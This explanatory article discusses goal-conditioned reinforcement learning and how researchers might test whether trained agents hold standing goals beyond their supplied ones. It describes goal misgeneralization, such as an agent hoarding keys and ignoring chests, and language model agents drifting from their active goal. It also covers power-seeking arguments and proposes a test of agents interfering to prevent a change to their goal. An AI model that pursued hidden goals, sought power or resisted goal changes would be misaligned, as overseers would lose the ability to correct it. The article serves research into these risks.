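# Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning agents and the question of goals of their own

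## Supplied goals and standing goals

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, an artificial agent receives its goal as an input along with its observations, and one neural network learns to pursue whichever goal it is given. This is one route to generalist agents, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes as agents that can "perceive, reason, and act effectively across diverse environments and tasks". For example, the AI company DeepMind trained goal-conditioned agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world it built with ramps, colored floors and loose objects. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the training. According to DeepMind's own summary, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last generation practiced on 3.4 million different tasks.

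Such a player might have the goal of holding a purple sphere in one episode (a single run of the game, two minutes long in real time) and of keeping away from it in another. The same network, with the same weights, would find and hold the sphere in the first episode and keep its distance just as well in the second. Stooke and colleagues do not report this exact pair, but XLand builds its goals from a vocabulary that includes "holding", "near" and their negations. The trained agent also plays both sides of hide and seek, where the seeker must see its opponent and the hider must stay out of sight.

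This player can hardly want the sphere itself, since a different input makes it avoid the sphere. It might want nothing that lasts from one episode to the next, or it might have one constant goal that explains both behaviors.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each moment the agent's world is in some state. In XLand, the state is the position, orientation and velocity of every object and player. The agent picks an action, which in XLand combines moving, turning, grabbing and using a gadget. It picks according to its policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. An XLand player sees only a camera image of the state and gets a reading of whatever it is carrying, so its policy works from everything it has observed so far in the episode. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent's training process receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the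 network so that actions followed by more reward become more probable. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) treats learning from reward as a weaker form of supervised learning, because nobody shows the learner the right answer.

The agent's objective is long-run reward, usually discounted. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, so the total, called the return, is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of the same reward now. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy; *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning* (2021) writes it V(s) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ | s₀ = s]. A value function is a learned estimate of that quantity.

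XLand gives a player a reward of 1 for each timestep in which its goal holds and 0 otherwise, over 900 timesteps. Without discounting, a player that needs 300 steps to find and lift the sphere and then holds it to the end earns 600. If the sphere rolls into view, the expected reward rises for a player whose goal is to hold it and falls for one whose goal is to avoid it, so the value of the same state differs with the goal. The policy and the value function therefore take the goal g as a further argument, written π(a | s, g) and V(s, g).

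### Three things called "the goal"

The word "goal" has too many meanings in this field. Stooke and colleagues write that a player's goal is to maximize the discounted number of timesteps "in which its goal is satisfied". The first "goal" is the training objective, and the second is the condition that the player receives as input. What the trained network pursues is a separate question.

Sutton and Barto's textbook, quoted in *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains* (2023), tells designers that the reward signal is "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved". *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains how to do this for any goal-driven task: make the reward positive when the goal is satisfied and zero or negative otherwise.

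This way of supplying goals has limits. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat a reward function as a kind of notation. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself; its meaning comes from the preferences between policies that the whole function expresses. Abel and Ho also restate a 2021 theorem by Abel and others: in any finite environment, some division of policies into good and bad cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the latest step. For example, suppose an agent passes two junctions whatever it does, and its designer wants it to turn the same way at both. If the agent gets a separate reward for its turn at each junction, then the total reward for left-left and right-right combined equals the total for left-right and right-left combined, so the two good policies cannot both score higher than both bad ones.

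Reward shapes an agent's policy during training. An XLand player never observes its reward, because Stooke and colleagues exclude it from the policy's inputs and give it only to a value estimator used for training.

The player does, by contrast, observe the goal input. In XLand it is a small matrix of 1s, 0s and −1s, with a companion table that names the relations. Changing a 1 to a −1 turns "be near the purple sphere" into "do not be near the purple sphere". Other systems supply a target state. In *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018), the agent receives this state at the start of each episode and, after its last action, a score between 0 and 1 for how well it achieved that state. During training the goal input determines the reward, so people easily confuse the two. After training the agent still receives goal inputs, but the reward is no longer used.

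What a trained network pursues depends on how it behaves across situations, including ones that training never covered, so neither the reward nor the input settles it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues on an agent trained to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing, in a new situation, an outcome other than the one the designers meant to reward. In a goal-conditioned agent, there can also be a mismatch between the goal given as input and what the network does with that input.

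### What counts as a standing goal

A standing goal is an outcome the agent pursues for its own sake, whatever its goal input, and for which it gives up some performance on the supplied goal. The definition requires this loss because agents do many things that don't affect their performance, and such habits are weak evidence of anything. Suppose an XLand player fetches a yellow cube on its way to every destination, arrives late, and so loses rewarded timesteps under goal after goal. It would be reasonable to suspect a standing goal, but not to conclude there is one, because other causes can produce the same behavior.

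Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines final goals as the ends an agent values for their own sakes, and instrumental subgoals as those it pursues only because they help with some other goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model navigating a grid. In one layout, the agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it did so every time. In another, the experimenters removed the door but left the key, which still systematically affected the agent's behavior. If the key mattered to the agent only as a means of opening the door, it should have had no effect without the door. Either a standing interest in keys or a mistaken guess that the key must be there for a reason would explain the result.

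Alternatively, the cube-fetching might be a habit, behavior that a situation triggers whether or not the outcome is still worth having. In a classic animal experiment that Abel and Ho describe, a rat learns to find water at one spot in a maze, and then the experimenter moves the water. Psychologists take it as evidence of a goal if the rat stops running to the old spot, and of a habit if it keeps going there. It is hard to tell goals from habits just by watching XLand players. DeepMind found it "difficult to pinpoint intentionality" in behaviors that often looked accidental but appeared consistently.

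In machine learning, "intrinsic motivation" commonly means an exploration bonus, which is extra reward that designers add during training to encourage the agent to try things, such as reaching unfamiliar states. The term doesn't imply that the agent has goals of its own. XLand training used a similar method. For the first two generations of agents, Stooke and colleagues replaced the reward rₜ with |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|, so that a player was rewarded for meeting its goal and again for undoing it. Later generations went back to the ordinary reward, though each began by partly imitating the previous generation. Experiments would be needed to determine whether any liking for change remains in the network after the bonus is removed.

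Added rewards can also change which behavior is best, sometimes in ways the designer didn't intend. Abel and Ho describe a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues on "shaping", the practice of rewarding intermediate progress. The extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if it has the form of a difference of potentials, which in effect means that it subtracts as much for losing progress as it adds for making it. A marathon runner who is paid for every improvement on the previous day, with no penalty for getting slower, would earn the most by repeatedly slackening off and improving again.

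### Why the question matters for AI risk

Much of the worry about advanced AI rests on claims about what agents will pursue. The argument from power-seeking, in the form Thorstad takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, starts from the premise that people will be able to build powerful, agentic systems and will have strong incentives to do so. The other premises are that systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than ones that only look attractive to deploy, that some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans, and that this will grow into the disempowerment of humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe. The step to power-seeking relies on instrumental convergence, Nick Bostrom's thesis that certain means help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation and acquiring resources are the usual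 examples.

Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will seek power. He observes that money would help with many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank. He notes that many arguments for the second claim assume that agents have goals and optimize them, which may not be obvious. But his own objection is that an agent usually has several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one.

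Tarsney, who thinks the convergence thesis contains some truth, makes the assumption explicit. His agent has one utility function u over final outcomes, and in every situation it follows a strategy with the highest expected u. An XLand player does not fit this model straightforwardly, because its apparent ranking of outcomes changes with its goal input. We could give it a different utility function for each input, in which case no goal need persist between episodes. Or we could treat the input as part of the outcome and say that the player always prefers outcomes in which the input's condition holds. Success at the training tasks fits both descriptions, but the difference matters for risk. A supplied goal might make power useful while the assignment lasts, which is a separate problem, whereas a standing goal could make power useful across all assignments.

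Generalist agents seem to be evidence for both sides. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Tarsney's rough definition of an agent includes goals, beliefs, and action that the agent believes will best achieve those goals, and a world model is at least something like the beliefs. But the 2025 paper defines its general agents as goal-conditioned policies. The optimal policy maximizes the chance of achieving each goal in a given set, and the definition doesn't require the agent to have a goal of its own.

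*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that most current AI systems respond to prompts "without maintaining stable goals across interactions". This fairly describes how people use them. It is less convincing as a claim about what the networks contain, because the weights persist between interactions even when memory does not, and they could encode a standing goal.

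### Four candidate answers

There are four candidate answers to the question of what the XLand player wants:

- It has no standing goal: the network is a skill that the input aims, and without an input there is nothing it is trying to bring about.
- It has a goal of satisfying the input, so that the player holding the sphere and the player avoiding it are after the same thing.
- It has leftover drives, pulls toward outcomes that paid under many training goals and that persist where they no longer pay.
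- There is no fact about what it wants beyond which description best predicts its behavior, a view close to that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Thorstad argues that misgeneralization narrows as training covers a broader range of environments, which is a reason to doubt that leftover drives survive in capable systems. He also reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rejected the idea of hoarding keys and leaving the chests shut. But GPT-4o's answer is evidence of what a model can explain. The experiment with the useless key tested what a language model agent did, and the key influenced its behavior. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports a similar result. Its experimenters told language model agents to minimize emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then to maximize profit for ten. Newer models consistently identified the new goal, but most of the models tested still drifted from the active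 goal at times. Drift toward an earlier instruction would not amount to a standing goal, since the experimenters had supplied that goal too, but it does show that an agent can recognize its current goal and still not act solely on it.

When Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through an episode, XLand players did almost as well as when they started fresh on a fixed goal. This result only weakly separates the four answers. A network with no standing goal would switch at once, and so would one whose standing goal was to satisfy its input. A network with leftover drives could also have done well on this test, because any drive in the weights could have lowered both scores.

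## How an agent is trained to take its goal as an input

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent trains on one reward function, so the first candidate for what it pursues is whatever that function rewards. A goal-conditioned agent trains on a family of reward functions, one for each goal. If training left a drive of its own in the agent's weights, that drive would have to come from something those functions share or from how the training program chooses among them.

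### The objective and the update

Let r(s, a, g) be the reward for taking action a in state s when the goal is g. At the start of each episode the training program draws a goal from a distribution p(g) and holds it fixed until the end. The policy should maximize the expected discounted reward, averaged over goals as well as over events within the episode:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, g) ], with g drawn from p(g).

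*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) gives the objective in this form for robot control. *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same discounted sum as the objective for agents that see only part of the state, as XLand players do.

Many methods train the policy by way of action values. Q(s, a, g) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards, all under goal g. After each observed step from s to a next state s′, the goal-conditioned Bellman update moves the estimate of Q(s, a, g) some of the way toward

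r(s, a, g) + γ max Q(s′, a′, g),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The same g appears in every term. The update compares actions under one goal and never compares goals, so nothing in it ranks holding the purple sphere above avoiding it.

The goal affects which action the agent picks, but not the physical result of that action. If a robot arm knocks a box to the left while trying to push it to the right, the box moves as it would have if left had been the aim. The training program can therefore use that one step to update the action's value for any goal. This requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn about one way of behaving from actions the agent took while behaving in another.

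Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, point out that goal-conditioned reinforcement learning can also be described as ordinary reinforcement learning. If we treat the state and goal (s, g) as a single enlarged state, there is one reward function, and the policy no longer depends on a separate goal. This description fits every goal-conditioned agent, including an untrained one, so it can't show that a particular network has the constant goal of satisfying its input.

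### One network for all goals

Before 2015, researchers could already learn a separate value function for each goal. The Horde architecture, for example, learned many value functions in parallel from one stream of experience, but it could not estimate values for a goal that had no value function of its own. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the collection with a single function V(s, g) that takes both the state s and the goal g as inputs.

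The simplest version feeds the state and the goal into one network side by side. Schaul and colleagues got better results with two networks. One turns the state into a short list of numbers φ(s), called an embedding, and the other turns the goal into an embedding ψ(g) of the same length. The value is the dot product of the two, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. To train the networks, they first made a table with a row for each state, a column for each goal and the known value in each cell. They used matrix factorization to find an embedding for every row and column so that the dot products approximately reproduce the table. Finally, they trained the networks to produce those embeddings from the states and goals. On a small grid world, this was about ten times faster than training everything at once.

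Because ψ takes a description of the goal as input, it can also embed goals that were not used in training, and it gives similar embeddings to similar goals. Schaul and colleagues tested this on a grid with deadly lava squares. They trained on a random half of the possible goals, with embeddings of only seven numbers, and the values for the other half were good enough to act on. The method worked poorly for goals outside the range of the training goals. In a maze of four rooms, with training goals in only three, the policy scored 24% (±8 points) on goals in the fourth, on a scale where random movement scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100%. Even that score depended on describing states and goals with the same features, which let the network apply what it had learned about states in the fourth room to goals there.

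Schaul and colleagues also compressed the maze's value table to three numbers per state, which gives some idea of what the shared weights hold. One number seemed to separate corners from the inside of rooms, and the other two together seemed to encode which room the agent was in. This information is useful for every goal and doesn't favor any particular place. So something in the network that stays the same across goals need not be a standing goal, since it could be a map of the environment.

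### Learning from missed goals

If the agent gets a reward only for reaching its goal, and it almost never does, then it learns almost nothing. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, solved this by treating a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. A hockey player who shoots wide of the net has still learned how to hit the spot where the puck went. The procedure has four steps:

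1. Draw a goal and a starting state, and let the agent act under that goal, with some random exploration.
2. Store each step in a replay buffer, a large memory of past experience, along with the goal and the reward under that goal.
3. Choose one or more goals that the agent did reach in the episode. Compute what the reward would have been under each of them, and store the same steps again with the new goal and the new reward.
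4. Draw random batches from the buffer and apply the Bellman update.

Step 3 is hindsight relabeling. It requires some way to find, for any state, a goal which that state satisfies.

Take a corridor of five cells. The agent starts in cell 1, its goal input is cell 5, and it can step left or right. Entering the goal cell pays 1 and ends the attempt, and every other step pays 0. All value estimates start at 0, and γ is 0.9. The agent steps right twice, and then time runs out with the agent in cell 3. The buffer now holds both steps twice:

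| Step | Reward with goal 5 | Reward with goal 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, right, to cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 2, right, to cell 3 | 0 | 1 |

The records with goal 5 leave every estimate at 0. With goal 3, a full update gives stepping right from cell 2 a value of 1. The next update gives stepping right from cell 1 a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The agent has learned how to get to cell 3 when given cell 3 as its goal.

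Because one network computes the values for every goal, raising the value of "right" when the goal is cell 3 tends to raise it for goals further along too. The agent is therefore more likely to start its next attempt at cell 5 by moving right. If the values were stored in a table instead, the entries for goal 5 would not improve. The relabeled record doesn't imply that stopping at cell 3 was acceptable when the goal was cell 5, and the original record, which is still in the buffer, lists no reward for that attempt.

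Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a bit-flipping task. The state is a row of n zeros and ones, and each action flips one of them. The program draws a random starting row and a random target row, and the agent gets −1 at every step until they match. An episode lasts n steps, which is enough to reach any target. The standard deep Q-network (DQN) algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits (8,192 possible rows). With relabeling, the same algorithm easily solved it up to 50 bits (about 10¹⁵ rows). They argue that exploration bonuses would not have helped, because there are too many rows to visit.

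"Hindsight Experience Replay" tested goal relabeling on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a point in the air. Without relabeling the arm learned none of the three tasks, and with it the arm learned all three almost perfectly. Training on many goals was also faster than training on one, so the paper recommends it even when only one goal matters. When the arm was instead rewarded for reducing the distance to the target, it failed at every task with or without relabeling. In some of those runs it learned not to touch the box at all, which an observer could have taken for a goal of avoiding boxes. The paper suggests that the penalty for pushing the box the wrong way made the arm less likely to try moving it.

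Results also depend on which goals are used for relabeling and how many. Andrychowicz and colleagues got the best results by relabeling each step with four or eight states that the agent reached later in the same episode. Using more than eight made things worse, because too little of the buffer then held the goals the agent had originally been given. Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found a similar tradeoff when they added relabeling to AlphaZero, an algorithm that plans by searching ahead. The agent struggled to learn with too few relabeled samples and became unstable with too many.

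### Forms of goal input

A goal can be a complete target state. This is the easiest form to relabel, since every state the agent reaches is itself a goal, but someone who wants a box in the corner would also have to specify where the robot's elbow should be. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore define a goal as a condition that a state either meets or fails. For the robot arm, the condition was that the object be within a set distance of a target point, and the arm could end up anywhere.

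A target image has the same problem, but worse, because it also fixes the lighting and background. Systems that use images usually compress them first with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. During training, some of these systems also generate practice goals by sampling random points from the compressed space. In *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination*, Nguyen, Ton and colleagues (2025) note that many of these goals are impossible, such as an object floating in mid-air, and waste training time. They screened out goals that broke physical laws or seemed out of reach, which cut the final distance to the goal in a pushing task from 0.11 to 0.04.

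Logical predicates, the form XLand uses, list the facts that must hold and leave everything else open. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025) shows that this can help relabeling by comparing three methods. Suppose the goal is a tower with block A on B and B on C, and the agent only puts B on C. The first method, the original kind of relabeling, makes the entire final state the new goal, including the position of every irrelevant block. The second keeps just the part of the original goal that the agent achieved, here B on C. The third replaces the block names with variables, so a tower of the right shape counts even if the agent built it from the wrong blocks. The agent learned general policies on large problems only with the second and third methods, which start it on small pieces of the goal and move on to larger ones as it improves,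 without anyone designing the sequence.

Language is the most convenient way for people to specify a goal. According to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of methods for scoring a robot's progress, language goals are easy to encode and work well for fairly simple tasks, but they can leave out physical detail, especially in long tasks. A goal image or a demonstration can supply some of the missing detail. Relabeling is also harder with language because it requires generating a sentence that accurately describes what the agent did.

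*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) mentions systems with a more unusual goal input, a level of expected return. The user asks for a score, and the agent tries to produce it.

These forms differ in how much of the agent's behavior they specify, and the agent's weights determine the rest. For example, two policies can both satisfy "put the box in the corner" every time, while only one of them always parks the arm on the left.

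### Newer methods

Contrastive reinforcement learning does not need a hand-written reward. It trains one network to embed a state and an action together and another to embed a goal. For a given state and action, the networks learn to tell later states in the same episode from states in other episodes. Comparing the two embeddings gives a score that reflects how likely the action is to lead to the goal, and the policy learns to pick actions with high scores. Like hindsight relabeling, the method uses states the agent happened to reach as goals to learn from.

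Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, tried this method with networks much deeper than the typical four or so layers of earlier work. Using 64 layers improved results two to five times on robotic manipulation, more than 20 times in long mazes and more than 50 times on tasks with a simulated humanoid. On eight of ten tasks, the deep version beat all the other goal-conditioned methods they tested. Much of the improvement came in sudden jumps. With four layers the humanoid fell over or threw itself toward the target, and with 16 it walked upright. In a maze with a wall in the way, it collapsed at 64 layers and vaulted over the wall at 256.

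Nobody had asked for vaulting, but the experiment gives no sign that the network had also picked up goals of its own. The goals were the same at every network depth, and the vault took the humanoid to the place specified in the input, so it is evidence of competence at reaching a supplied goal.

Designers have also proposed many goal embeddings meant to capture how long it takes to get from one state to another, on the premise that more accurate embeddings will give better control. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that existing evaluations do not isolate the effect of embedding accuracy on control.

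Goal-conditioned supervised learning simplifies the training further. It relabels each episode with a state the agent reached, then trains the policy to imitate the agent's own actions as if an expert aiming for that state had chosen them. It uses no rewards or value estimates. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) identifies a weakness in this method. If an agent sets out from A for B and ends up at C, it learns a route to C but doesn't learn that this was a bad way to get to B. For example, if a planetary rover wandered at first, the method would relabel its wandering as success and train it to keep doing so.

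Their remedy uses each episode twice. One part of the training teaches the agent to imitate the episode's actions under the relabeled goal. The other keeps the original goal and lowers the estimated chance of success for actions that ended far from it. A separate network estimates this distance by learning which states tend to occur close together in time in the agent's own experience. In their tests, this method matched or beat the leading relabeling methods and overcame biases in the agent's initial policy that the simpler method had kept.

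### What the procedure rewards

In the corridor, the agent is rewarded for being in cell 3 when the goal is cell 3, but not when it is cell 5. Averaged over training, the reward for entering a cell equals the probability that the program selects that cell as the goal. If the program selects all five equally often, every cell gives the same average reward, and the agent can do better than that only by reading the input and going to the cell it specifies.

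Suppose instead that the program names cell 5 in 60% of episodes and each of the others in 10%. An agent that follows its input perfectly gains nothing by favoring cell 5. But an agent that cannot yet read its input does best by always heading for cell 5, and one that reads it unreliably does best by favoring cell 5 when it is uncertain which cell was named. A skewed distribution of goals could therefore leave an agent with a tendency to head for the common ones, which we should expect mostly when the input is unfamiliar or unclear.

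Relabeling changes the distribution again. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual practice, in which an update keeps the original goal with probability 1/(k + 1), where k is typically 4 or 8. So between 80% and 89% of updates use a goal that the agent has already reached. If the agent rarely gets past cell 3 early on, it gets a lot of practice at reaching cells 2 and 3 and very little at reaching cell 5. This makes it better at reaching some goals than others, but that isn't the same as wanting them, since each relabeled record still rewards only reaching the cell set as its goal. The imbalance should also shrink with training, as Andrychowicz and colleagues observe that the relabeled goals become harder as the agent improves. But this correction can fail, as the rover's self-reinforcing wandering illustrates.

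Relabeling produces a more serious bias, survivorship bias, in stochastic environments, where the same action can have different outcomes. The bias arises because relabeling picks the new goal after the outcome is known. If a robot runs a red light and gets across, the far side of the road can become its relabeled goal, and the record shows a success. If it crashes, the far side never becomes the relabeled goal, so no relabeled record shows the crash as a failure to get across.

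This error can be large. If we add a "jump" action to the corridor that sends the agent to one of the five cells with equal probability and freezes it there, a jump reaches any given goal one time in five, so its true value is 0.2. But every relabeled jump is a success, since the relabeled goal is wherever the agent landed. With k = 4 and the original goals spread evenly, the estimated value is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.84. Walking from cell 1 to cell 5 takes four steps and has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73, so the agent will jump instead, even though it will freeze in the wrong cell four times out of five.

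Blier and Ollivier proved that relabeling overestimates an action like this for every goal and from every state in which the agent can still move. In their experiment, the agent learned to choose that action every time. They also proved that the bias disappears in deterministic environments, where the state and the action determine the next state, provided the agent can reach every target from every start. This helps explain why relabeling works so well in simulated robotics. Schramm and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a grid with a short path and a long one, where the short path had a 75% chance of disabling the robot. An agent trained with relabeling preferred the short path and succeeded less often than one trained without it.

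Their correction distinguishes the goal the agent was following from the goal used to compute the reward, and weights each record to cancel the effect of choosing the second goal after the fact. They report that this counteracts the bias while keeping the speed of relabeling. Blier and Ollivier's own unbiased methods avoid relabeling but give noisier estimates.

An agent that jumps and freezes under every goal input falls far short of the goals it is given. Its training suggests that it does this because it overestimates the chance that a jump will take it to the specified goal. That explanation is simpler than a standing goal of holding still, which an observer could infer from the behavior alone.

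## What behavior would show a standing goal

Inferring a goal from behavior alone relies on what Dennett calls the intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Under the physical stance, we instead predict its behavior from its makeup and the laws of physics. Dennett holds that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

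*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two stances on three examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The intentional stance fits the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, very well, even though the network only reacts to the board. "It wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, while a mechanical description would be a long list of weights.

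As with the Go network, we can predict an XLand player's behavior by ascribing a goal to it. "It wants to hold the purple sphere" predicts the behavior well until the goal input changes, so we are justified in ascribing the supplied goal. To justify ascribing a standing goal too, we would need it to predict behavior that the supplied goal doesn't.

Any sequence of actions also fits some goal, because someone can write a utility function that rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that any measure of goal-directedness needs a way to avoid this trivial result.

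### Many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behavior to infer the reward function the agent is maximizing. Ng and Russell, who published algorithms for it in 2000, recognized that more than one reward function can fit the same behavior. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward fits whatever the agent does. Abel and Ho add the classical result that preferences determine a utility function only up to its scale and zero point.

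Some of the remaining candidate rewards predict different behavior when the environment changes. Suppose an agent always walks to the northeast corner of a room, where there is a yellow sphere. A reward for being in the corner and a reward for being near the sphere fit this behavior equally well, but they predict different behavior once somebody moves the sphere.

The observer also has to guess how well the agent plans. An agent that always reaches the sphere could be a competent planner that likes spheres, or it could hate spheres and always choose the worst action for its own goal. The second explanation adds only a minus sign to the first, so it is hardly more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem. The observer needs some further assumption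 about the agent's competence.

Varying the environment helps an observer identify an agent's goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer who can design environments and watch the agent in each one can in principle identify its goal. The result assumes that the agent sees everything, maximizes utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments. Trained networks are unlikely to meet those conditions.

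With a goal-conditioned agent, the observer can also vary the goal input. This helps if we assume that one component of the reward stays the same across inputs, because that component has to fit the agent's behavior under all of them. Without that assumption, each input may come with its own hidden reward, so each is a separate problem with no unique answer. The supplied goal also has a known reward, which gives us a unit for measuring how much weight the agent gives to anything else.

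An agent that interprets every instruction as "do this, and visit the yellow sphere" behaves just like an agent that follows instructions and has a standing goal of visiting the sphere. Researchers would have to look inside the network to tell whether the behavior comes from a quirk in how the network processes its input or from a standing goal elsewhere in the weights.

### Putting a price on a detour

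We can model an agent with a standing goal as maximizing

R_g + λR₀,

where R_g is the reward for the supplied goal g, R₀ is a reward that doesn't depend on g, and λ is the weight the agent gives it. If λ is zero, the agent has no standing goal.

Suppose a hypothetical agent acts in one room under twenty unrelated goals, none of which involves the yellow sphere. As in XLand, R_g is 1 for each timestep in which the goal holds. Let R₀ be 1 the first time the agent touches the sphere and 0 otherwise. Touching the sphere adds six steps to the best route, so the agent loses six timesteps of R_g. It makes the detour under 17 of the goals and goes straight to its goal under the other three.

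A perfect maximizer would make the detour every time if λ were above 6 and never if λ were below 6. The mixed result implies that either the three exceptions differ in some way or the agent chooses somewhat randomly. A common model of random choice is

P(detour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(λ − 6))),

where β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. Seventeen detours in twenty gives β(λ − 6) ≈ 1.73. If β is 1, then λ is about 7.7, but if β is 0.1, then λ is about 23. So the data fit both a mild liking that the agent pursues reliably and a strong one that it pursues erratically.

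A second experiment can separate λ and β. Suppose the experimenter moves the sphere so that the detour costs twelve steps, and the agent now takes it under only three of the twenty goals. The odds have exactly reversed, so the break-even point is halfway between the two detour costs, at nine steps. This makes λ about 9 and β about 0.58. One touch of the sphere is worth about nine timesteps of the supplied goal, though this is a rough estimate from only twenty goals.

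It also matters that the agent leaves the sphere afterwards. If R₀ gave the same reward for every timestep in contact with the sphere, an agent that found the detour worthwhile would do better to stay there.

Discounting could explain the three exceptions. With γ = 0.99, a six-step delay reduces the discounted reward by about 5.3 units if the goal is ten steps away but by only 0.8 if it is 200 steps away. An agent with a constant preference for the sphere would therefore skip it mainly when the supplied goal was close. An experimenter who ignored discounting might wrongly conclude that the agent's preference for the sphere depended on its instructions.

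None of this shows that the agent values the sphere for its own sake, because λ also includes the effect of any help that the agent gets or expects from the sphere. To rule out real usefulness, the experimenter could fix the sphere to the floor, so that the agent can't carry it, stand on it or block anything with it. The detour to the sphere might also give the agent a better view of the room, in which case the agent should keep going there when a gray box replaces the sphere. The experimenter could also put the goal object in plain view from the start, so that the agent has nothing to find out.

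A mistaken expectation is harder to exclude. If yellow spheres usually lay near goal objects during training, the agent may go to the sphere because it expects the goal to be there. Putting the goal in plain view weakens this explanation too, but a network can also overestimate how much an action helps, as with the jumping agent. Retraining in rooms where the detour never helps wouldn't distinguish a standing goal from a mistaken expectation, because training on R_g alone penalizes both.

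### Six tests and their rival explanations

Each of the following tests bears on whether an agent has a standing goal for the sphere, and each has its own rival explanation.

| Test | Result expected from a standing goal | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Give many unrelated goals | Visits to the sphere under most of them | A shared skill, such as looking around before acting |
| Make visits more costly | The agent gives up supplied reward, up to some limit | It doesn't know the shorter route |
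| Block the usual path | It finds another way to the sphere | It has learned a reaction to anything yellow in view |
| Devalue the outcome | Visits stop | Habit, if they continue |
| Leave the goal input empty | It heads for the sphere | The network is reacting to an unfamiliar input |
| Let it foresee and prevent a goal change | It interferes when its access to the sphere is at stake | It is protecting its current supplied goal |

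Blocking the path is a good test if the agent loses sight of the sphere on the new route. An agent that turns away from the sphere, fetches a ramp and climbs over the wall is doing more than reacting to the color yellow. But if it stays pressed against the wall at the point nearest the sphere, we learn little, because it may want the sphere but not know how to use a ramp.

Devaluing an outcome means making it worthless, as in the experiment with the rat and the moved water, for which Abel and Ho cite the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. This is harder with a trained network, which can't be made ill or learn new values while its weights are frozen. One option is to satisfy the supposed goal in advance. If the agent wants to hold a yellow sphere and starts the episode already holding one, it should no longer detour to where the sphere usually lies. If it goes there anyway, the detour is probably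 a habit.

An agent that visited the sphere only to open a door should lose interest when the door is gone, while an agent with a standing goal should keep visiting. Both should stop if the experimenter devalues the sphere by putting it in the agent's hand beforehand, but an agent acting from habit should continue. An experimenter therefore needs both to remove the door and to devalue the sphere to distinguish a standing goal from an instrumental subgoal and from a habit.

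The empty goal input is the most sensitive test. When R_g is zero, the agent maximizes λR₀ alone, so even a tiny λ could determine everything it does, and a positive result doesn't show how large λ is. If the agent goes to the sphere when it has no instructions but never gives up a timestep to reach it when it has them, its preference isn't a standing goal in the sense used here. The network may also never have been trained on an empty input, so it could treat an all-zero goal matrix like the most similar goal from training, or pursue the goals that were most common there. In a related test, DeepMind ran a version of SIMA, its agent for 3D video games, without language input.

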